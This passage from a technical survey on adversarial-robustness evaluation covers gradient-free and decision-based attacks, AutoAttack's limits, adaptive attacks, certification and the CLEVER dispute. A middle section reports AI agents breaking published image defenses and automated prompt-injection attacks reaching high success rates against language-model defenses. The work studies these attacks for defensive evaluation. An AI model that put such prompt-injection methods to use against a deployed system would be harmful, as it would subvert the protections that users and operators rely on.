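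Decision-based attacks need only the predicted label. They start from a misclassified image, such as a photograph of another class, and search the line between it and the original for the classifier's decision boundary. If the two images differ by at most 128 grey levels per pixel, halving the interval seven times locates a change of label to within one grey level. HopSkipJump, one such attack, then tries random changes to the image at the boundary and combines them, adding those that leave it misclassified and subtracting the others. The result points roughly towards the misclassified side. The attack takes a step in that direction, searches back towards the original image for the boundary, and repeats.

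Saturation doesn't affect attacks that use only the predicted label, because the label is the same at a margin of 20 or 200. Rounding doesn't stop them either, because the search can jump over the flat stretches it creates. But each query yields very little information, so these attacks need many queries. They can also converge to a distant part of the boundary and miss a small misclassified region much closer to the image.

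A randomized classifier disrupts decision-based attacks, as it does Square, because one wrong label during a binary search can discard the half that contains the boundary. Averaging several runs per query helps but multiplies the computation.

### Results on networks without masking

On a network with useful gradients, an attack that estimates the gradient should do worse than one that computes it. Boytsov and colleagues tested this on three CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary adversarial training and no front end. The table gives accuracy on 2,000 images. The last row shows the single ResNet-18 with a front end for comparison.

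| Network | No attack | Finite-difference PGD | Ordinary PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 65% | 53% | 42% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 76% | 62% | 53% |
| ResNet-101, adversarially trained | 78% | 65% | 52% |
| ResNet-18 with front end | 91% | 5% | 88% |

In the last row, where the gradient is masked, the order of the two attacks is reversed.

The finite-difference attack was at a disadvantage because it ran for 10 steps from one starting point, while ordinary PGD ran for 50 steps from each of five. To save queries, it also moved pixels in random groups of five, using one estimated slope per group. If the true slopes have equal sizes and random signs, this moves about 31% of the pixels the wrong way. The first three rows are therefore what one would expect without masking, but they don't rule out milder masking that a stronger gradient-free attack might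 expose.

Gradient-free attacks can fail badly on large images even when the network has no defense. On an undefended ImageNet vision transformer with a perturbation limit of 4/255, ordinary PGD reduced accuracy to 0%, Square to 18%, and finite-difference PGD to only 60%. If that network's gradient had been masked, an evaluator who relied on finite differences could have reported 60% robust accuracy when the true figure was 0%.

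### What AutoAttack combines

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein released in 2020, runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) lists them as two versions of APGD, one with cross-entropy and one with the difference-of-logits ratio, plus FAB and Square. At fixed checkpoints, APGD either keeps its step size or halves it and restarts from the best point found so far. The user needs to set only the number of steps. FAB looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake by repeatedly treating the nearby decision boundary as flat and moving towards it.

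The combination handles masking from a saturated softmax better than masking from a JPEG step, the two main causes. A saturated softmax removes the gradient only for APGD with cross-entropy, because the other three attacks work from the logits. A JPEG step blocks the gradient for both versions of APGD and for FAB, which leaves only Square. The combination's version for random classifiers, which averages 20 gradient samples per step, doesn't include Square, so a JPEG step blocks the gradient for all its attacks.

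The standard set has nonetheless corrected many published claims. Talluri reports that Croce and Hein used it to test more than 50 defended models. In all but one case, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, often by more than 10 percentage points.

AutoAttack can also fail by a wide margin on classifiers that aren't random. Boytsov and colleagues put front ends on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks and ran AutoAttack's full standard set of attacks at 8/255. They then attacked each network without its front end and tested the resulting images on the network with the front end restored.

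| Limit used to train the backbone | No attack | Three gradient attacks | With Square added | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 95.2% | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% |
| 4/255 | 92.2% | 90.6% | 56.4% | 32.6% |
| 8/255 | 84.8% | 82.6% | 60.8% | 43.6% |

Square caused most of the drop in accuracy, but accuracy was still 17 to 26 points higher than under the transfer attack. The transfer attack required no new optimizer and relied only on the fact that the front end barely changes the image.

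Different versions of the same attack can also give different results. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) compared 102 attacks on nine networks and found that seemingly minor differences in code can greatly change how robust a model looks. APGD was among the few attacks that consistently did well.

### The argument for adaptive attacks

A real attacker chooses an attack after seeing the defense, but when the set of attacks is fixed, the defender knows it in advance. Researchers can then exploit its weaknesses without meaning to. If they try a hundred ideas and publish the one with the highest AutoAttack accuracy, they are selecting for real robustness and for anything else that makes AutoAttack fail.

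*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) shows how much an adaptive attack can weaken a JPEG defense. It tested ways of cleaning screenshots of web-shop pages before an AI agent reads them. With JPEG compression at quality 60, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who didn't know the defense, but 8.3% against one who used BPDA to attack through the compression. The test covered only 60 cases, but the 95% intervals (28.3–51.7% and 1.7–16.7%) don't overlap.

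Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 defenses in 2020, most of which had come with some attempt at an adaptive attack. No single technique worked on all of them. For example, attacking k-Winners-Take-All required finite differences, while attacking the error-correcting-code defense required removing tanh and the logarithm. They concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need tuning to the particular defense.

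Adaptive attacks depend on the skill and patience of whoever designs them, so defenses tested by different people are hard to compare. AutoAttack applies the same test to every defense, which is why Boytsov and colleagues still recommend automatic evaluation as a baseline.

The claim that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" could mean that no fixed script can break every defense, or that only people can design the right attack. AutoAttack's failures support the first meaning. AI agents test the second by reading a defense's code and writing a new attack for it.

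### AI agents that attack published defenses

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can break 75 implementations of image defenses. Of these, 51 come from real research code and 24 from a self-study course that rewrote known defenses to make them easy to analyse. For each implementation, the agent receives the code and 1,000 images and must return altered images within a fixed limit, which is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A defense counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the unaltered ones.

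The agents worked through four steps: run the defense, make it differentiable, attack it with one gradient step, and extend the attack to PGD. In March 2025, the best agent on real code, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed these steps for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 implementations, so it broke about 21% of them. It failed to get a usable gradient for 18 of the 31 defenses it could run. It couldn't differentiate nine of these, almost always because of a non-differentiable component. For the other nine, it got a gradient, but the one-step attack using it failed. In one case, the agent had replaced a non-differentiable operation's gradient with the sum of the input pixels.

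Some of the failures were unrelated to gradients. The agents broke none of the 16 defenses written for the first version of TensorFlow, mostly because they kept calling functions that the old library didn't have.

The results improved within months. In the final version of the paper, from July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues report these success rates:

| Attacker | Real research code | Rewritten course defenses |
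|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 37% | 87% |

Even a perfect attacker might not reach 100%, because some of the defenses may be robust. For example, the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network fell from 87.1% to 47.0% under PGD, which would not count as a break. The models behind the 37% result are also well over a year old, so it is weak evidence of what current agents can do.

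Most newer results concern language models. A common attack on these models is prompt injection, which hides instructions in text the model reads so that the model follows them instead of the user's.

- In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reported success rates above 90% against most of 12 defenses whose original papers had reported rates near zero. The attackers included people as well as algorithms.
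- *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, also from 2025, found that coding assistants that read a defense's code could raise attack success by up to 50–60% on three prompt-injection defenses.
- In *Claudini* (2026), first released in March 2026, agents wrote new attack algorithms, one of which succeeded in 100% of tests against a model trained to resist prompt injection, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method.
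- In June 2026, *AutoDojo* (2026) tested five defenses that had almost completely stopped a fixed set of attacks. Its adaptive attack regained ground against four of them, but not against the fifth, called Progent.

These results contradict the claim that only people can design adaptive attacks. The agents in *Claudini* mostly recombined and tuned known methods, but so have many human attacks on image defenses. Each defense still needs its own analysis, even if a machine does it. As with any failed attack, an agent's failure to break Progent leaves open whether Progent is secure or a better attacker could break it.

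### Exact verification and certified bounds

A proof of robustness covers every allowed change to the input, so it doesn't depend on how well an attack searches. Exact verification determines whether an adversarial example exists for each image. Certified bounds take less compute, but they either prove that the model is robust on an image or are inconclusive.

A small network shows the difference. Its input x can be anything from −1 to 1, and the correct class leads by

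1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The lead equals 1.5 minus the size of x, so it never falls below 0.5 and the network is robust. A simple certified method, interval bounds, computes the range of each unit separately. Both ReLU units can reach 1, so the method can only guarantee a lead of 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, and it answers "don't know". It has missed the fact that the two units can't both be 1 for the same x.

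An exact verifier splits the problem into cases. When x is positive, the second unit is zero and the lead is at least 0.5. When x is negative, the first unit is zero and the same bound holds. This completes the proof, but each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so 30 of them could produce about a billion.

Neither method needs a gradient. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so an interval can be carried through a JPEG step by rounding its endpoints. If a coefficient of 37.4 can move by 64 either way, its decoded value lies between −32 and 96. Masking can't make such a proof wrongly succeed, though the intervals may be too wide to prove anything.

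A third method limits how fast the logits can change. Let g(x) be the correct logit minus a particular wrong one. If the gradient of g never has a length above K near the image, then

g(x + v) ≥ g(x) − K‖v‖

so the wrong class can't win unless the change v is at least g(x)/K long. With a lead of 3 and K = 10, every change shorter than 0.3 is safe. The guarantee requires a K that holds everywhere in the region, including places that nobody has sampled.

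Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to an image many times and returns the label the classifier outputs most often. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label's true share is at least p, with p > ½, no change to the image shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The proof doesn't analyse the network's layers, so the classifier may contain JPEG or any other operation. The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the original classifier on a single image.

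### A certificate and an attack on the same images

Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 images. A certificate proves that the classifier is right on 400 of them under every allowed change, and the best attack leaves 550 correctly classified. Then:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

40% ≤ robust accuracy ≤ 55%

The other 150 images are undecided because the attack did not break them and the certificate did not cover them. If a better attack breaks 60 of these and a tighter certificate covers another 50, the range narrows to between 45% and 49%. No image can be both certified and broken, so an image in both lists indicates a bug.

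Certified accuracy of 0% doesn't imply masking. Many ordinary adversarially trained networks have almost no certified accuracy under simple bounds because the bounds are too loose. If an attack leaves such a network with 80% accuracy, the evaluator knows only that its robust accuracy is between 0% and 80%.

The range is often so wide mainly because verification takes so much computation. In 2018, Weng, Zhang and colleagues wrote in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that exact verification of one image on a network with a few hundred units could take hours. Verifiers have since become much faster by combining bounds with case splitting on graphics processors, but they still work best on networks trained to be easy to verify. Exact verification of a large ImageNet classifier at the usual limits was still infeasible in 2026. In a survey that year, Talluri wrote that the field relies on running attacks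 partly because certification takes a prohibitive amount of computation.

Randomized smoothing scales to large networks but guarantees robustness only to small per-pixel changes. If all of 100,000 noisy copies of an image get the same label, with σ = 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale, the label is guaranteed at 99.9% confidence against changes with a Euclidean length of up to about 0.95. When every value in the image changes by the same amount, this limit allows a change of about 4.4/255 per value in a 32 by 32 colour image and only about 0.6/255 in a 224 by 224 one. More noise would extend the guarantee but make the images harder to classify.

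Proofs can also contain mistakes. Talluri reports that the SoundnessBench benchmark revealed bugs in three established verifiers. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold for the actual program, which rounds its numbers.

### The dispute over CLEVER

Weng and colleagues introduced the CLEVER score earlier in 2018 to try to get something like a certificate for large networks without the heavy computation. It uses the formula g(x)/K but estimates K by sampling. The evaluator computes the length of the gradient at many random points near the image, then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the largest length in the region. The score is capped at the region's radius.

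Goodfellow objected that an estimate of a bound is not a bound. If the true K in the earlier example is 10 but sampling suggests 6, the score rises from 0.3 to 0.5, and an adversarial example could lie in between. Gradient masking can make the error much larger. Goodfellow's example puts a staircase in front of an ordinary vulnerable network:

h(x) = ceil(255x) / 255

Rounding each pixel up to the next of 255 levels hardly changes the picture. But the rounding function has zero slope almost everywhere, so every sampled gradient is zero and the network gets the highest possible CLEVER score.

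CLEVER's theory excludes functions with jumps, so Goodfellow also replaced each jump with a steep ramp. If the ramps are narrow enough, CLEVER's samples will probably miss them all. For an image with 3,072 values and about 200,000 samples, a 50% chance of missing them requires ramps that cover about a billionth of each step. Such ramps work in theory, but 32-bit numbers are too coarse to represent them. Goodfellow also argued that every function on a digital computer changes in jumps. A sigmoid unit inside the network can saturate until its gradient rounds to zero, and CLEVER does not detect this.

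In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng and colleagues replied that these concerns "can be safely eliminated". CLEVER uses the logits, so a saturated softmax doesn't affect it. It samples many points, so it should escape a small region with misleading gradients. It is also meant for designers, who know about any non-differentiable layer and can use BPDA to get past it. To demonstrate this, they computed CLEVER scores for 100 ImageNet images on a DenseNet, replacing each transformation with the identity on the backward pass. A higher score means the network should withstand a larger change to the image.

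| Input transformation | Second most likely class | Random class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.142 | 0.356 | 0.447 |
| Reduction to 3 bits | 0.102 | 0.262 | 0.347 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 0.115 | 0.278 | 0.363 |

The scores fell when Weng and colleagues added either transformation, so masking no longer inflated them. This answers the staircase example if the evaluator knows the staircase is there.

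Using BPDA with CLEVER doesn't answer the main objection, because CLEVER then samples the gradient of the network behind the transformation, while a guarantee has to cover the transformation as well. JPEG can turn a change of one grey level into a change of two, so the defended classifier may be more sensitive than those gradients suggest. All the CLEVER scores were below the average size of the changes found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, as true lower bounds would be, but overestimates can also fall below that average.

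Also, using the logits protects only against saturation at the output, whereas Goodfellow had described saturated units inside the network. k-Winners-Take-All would be another hard case, because sampled gradients would miss its discontinuities. An evaluator could apply BPDA only after recognising the problem, and CLEVER cannot detect it.
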